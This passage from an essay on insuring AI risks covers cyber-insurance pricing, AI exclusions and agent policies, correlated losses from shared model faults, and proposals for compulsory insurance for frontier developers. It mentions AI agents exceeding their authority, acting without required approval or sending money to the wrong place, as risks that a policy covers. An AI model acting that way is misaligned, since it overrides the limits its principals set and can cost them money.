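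According to Trout, researchers found that cyber insurers struggle to judge how secure a particular company is. Premiums depend heavily on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry, so a company that doubled its security spending might pay almost the same premium. The researchers also found that insurers help customers hire lawyers who hide damaging information after an attack. This can reduce what the customer owes, but also makes it harder for anyone to learn from the attack.

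Cyber insurers impose some useful conditions. Some won't cover a company unless its staff must give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when they log in. This is easy to check and makes a stolen password much less useful.

Cyber insurance has also been profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Claims jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised their prices. Trout blames the jump on the pandemic, which few people had expected to affect cyber insurance.

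He takes the profits as evidence that insurers price the total risk fairly well. But insurers can profit by charging more or covering less, even if their customers are no more secure than before.

### What insurers sell for AI

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review, one removes cover for injuries, property damage and some advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. If a shop's policy included that exclusion and its chatbot told a customer to cover a heater's vent, the insurer could refuse to pay for the resulting fire. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion that may apply to any claim in which AI played a part.

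A business whose insurance excludes AI has more reason to test its chatbot, because it can't pass the losses on to its insurer. But someone whose house burns down because of the chatbot's mistake may get nothing if the business has little money. The insurer also has no reason to inspect a chatbot whose failures it doesn't cover.

Other insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027. According to another article in National Law Review, it could pay when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or sends money to the wrong place. A policy like this might have helped PocketOS, whose loss an ordinary cyber policy might not have covered.

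However, the amounts covered are often small. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it for AI. The Wall Street Journal report *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (Hindustan Times, autumn 2026) says that Munich Re, one of the largest companies that insure other insurers, sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models.

Insurers that specialise in AI told the newspaper that the largest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in making the need for insurance look large, but $50 million would pay only 0.5% of even a $10 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that such cover doesn't exist.

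Before agreeing to cover an AI system, insurers often measure its error rate on simulated tasks, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. Trout and colleagues want insurers to also hire people to attack the system, use test scores to set premiums, and repeat the tests while the policy runs. Customers who can't see how reliable a model is could then learn something from whether an insurer will cover it and at what price.

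An insurer will mostly test for the failures its policy covers. If the policy covers wrong answers but excludes damage to power grids, the insurer has good reason to measure how often the model gives wrong answers, but little reason to find out whether it can attack a power grid. A developer could advertise such a policy as proof of safety even if nobody had checked for the most dangerous failures.

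Insurance may also affect executives personally. The investor David Sacks, who sits on a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to protect a company's directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally. Directors might then fix problems faster, but they might also prefer that staff not report them, for the same reason a company may avoid a test that could confirm a fault.

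Insurers haven't settled on an approach. Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, was considering further exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs excluded AI. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has its own reasons to object to exclusions.

### One fault, thousands of claims

According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. If each claim were for $1 million, the total would be $10 billion.

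Correlated losses are losses that hit many customers at once because of a shared cause. Ordinary insurance works because most losses aren't correlated. One driver's crash doesn't make a driver in another city crash, so an insurer with many drivers can predict its total claims quite well.

Suppose each business that uses an AI model has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The table compares failures that strike businesses independently with a fault in a shared model that strikes them all in the same year. Expected claims are the same in both cases. The typical swing is one standard deviation, so for the larger groups, claims would fall within one swing of the average in roughly two years out of three.

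| Policyholders | Expected claims a year | Typical swing if failures are independent | Claims in the year a shared fault strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $1 million | $100 million |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $10 billion |
| 1 million | $10 billion | $100 million | $1 trillion |

If failures are independent, the swing in an insurer's yearly claims shrinks from 100% of the expected amount to 1% as it adds policyholders. But a bad year caused by a shared fault costs 100 times the average, however many policyholders the insurer has. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare funds.

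The correlation doesn't have to be perfect to cause trouble. If p is each policyholder's chance of a loss, L is the size of the loss, N is the number of policyholders and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the average loss is:

p(1 − p)L² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding policyholders shrinks the second term in the brackets but does not change the correlation, ρ. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the typical swing in the average loss per policyholder never falls below about $31,000, three times the expected loss of $10,000.

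An insurer can still cover such a risk if it holds enough money, but this makes the insurance expensive. To survive a shared fault among 10,000 policyholders, it would need about $10 billion. If investors wanted 5% a year for putting that money at risk, each policyholder would have to pay $50,000 on top of its $10,000 expected loss. If failures were independent, a reserve of $30 million would usually be enough and would add only $150 per policyholder.

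Hurricanes also damage many houses at once, and insurers cover them by spreading the risk over many regions and selling part of it to other insurers. An AI insurer could similarly cover businesses that use different models, but its ability to spread the risk would be limited because three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If an insurer's 10,000 policyholders were divided equally among three models, a fault in one model would still produce $3.3 billion of claims, and such faults would happen about three times as often as if they all used the same one.

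Some insurers therefore exclude failures that affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from a failure at the model's provider for now, because they consider such losses uninsurable. This is sensible for the insurers, but it leaves customers unprotected against the failure they can do least to prevent, and it gives their insurers little reason to check the provider's work.

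### Compulsory insurance for the largest developers

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only for certain catastrophes. Each policy would cover at least $2 billion and could not exclude biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure or the other disasters that insurers usually leave out.

Trout warns against a law that makes many firms buy cover of about $100 million for every kind of AI harm. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where they could, and do little to inspect firms. The largest companies could meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that a company owns and that covers only that company. Google's captive would have little reason to demand more care than Google wanted, so he would not let captives satisfy the law.

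Insurers might not be willing to sell the larger policies. Insurers told Trout that a few companies might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but he doubts they would offer much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. If the chance of a full payout were 1% a year, the expected claim would be $20 million, so most of the developer's premium would pay for the insurer's uncertainty.

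Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual insurer. It could return unused premiums to its members, borrow their engineers and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

A mutual insurer owned by five developers couldn't spread losses as a car insurer does. If one developer caused a $2 billion loss, the average cost would be $400 million per developer, and the same accident might scare away customers from all five. The mutual's main value would be to give each developer a reason and a right to inspect the others.

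Nuclear operators could more easily accept inspectors on loan from one another because most sold electricity in different areas and had little to lose by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret. A developer might reasonably worry that an inspector on loan from a rival would learn how its next model works. Independent inspectors would reduce that risk, but much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

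#### Setting the price

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could accurately judge an individual AI developer's risk. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but says a government agency would face the same difficulty. He adds that even a crude premium based on the scale of a developer's operations could discourage it from deploying AI too widely, and that an insurer could still require particular safeguards.

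This is a fair reply, but it gives up part of the case for insurance, because a premium based on scale wouldn't reward better testing. The flat fees for nuclear plants that Trout criticised had the same problem. The insurer would have to make the extra testing a condition of cover, so it would need to know which tests were worth requiring.

#### Capture and box-ticking

Developers who owned a mutual insurer might set its standards or premiums too low. They could also write rules that a new competitor couldn't afford to follow. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial rating, which should make it harder to underprice the risk. The requirement wouldn't stop members from agreeing on weak inspections.

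Under negligence law, an insurer that covers the whole industry may even prefer low standards. Courts often judge a company against normal practice, so if one developer adopts a better test, the others may look negligent for not using it. The insurer would then owe more on those developers' policies. Strict liability would avoid this problem.

Strict liability would also make paperwork less useful as a legal defense. Shauhin Talesh, who studied insurance against discrimination claims, found that insurers mostly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits and did less to promote fair workplaces. An AI insurer might similarly ask for training certificates and signed policies that help in court but don't make the model safer. These documents would save the insurer much less money if the developer had to pay regardless of fault.

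Insurers might lobby against new liability for the developers they cover, though Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence on American liability reforms. Private inspections might also give governments an excuse not to build their own expertise, a concern Trout takes seriously. But insurers have sometimes helped regulators, for example by lobbying for compulsory airbags in new cars.

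#### Losses above the limit

An insurer that sold a $2 billion policy would bear only a small share of a much larger loss. In the earlier example, a $300 million safeguard would halve a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, but it would reduce the insurer's expected claims by only $10 million a year. The insurer would therefore have little reason to require the safeguard or to offer a discount large enough to pay for it.

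Trout thinks the same precautions often protect against both insurable disasters and larger ones. In his 2024 paper, he suggested that raising a cap on liability far beyond about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. A $2 billion limit is only a hundredth of that. Cheap precautions might still be worth requiring under such a policy, but a safeguard as expensive as the one in the example would need a much higher limit or a law that required it directly.
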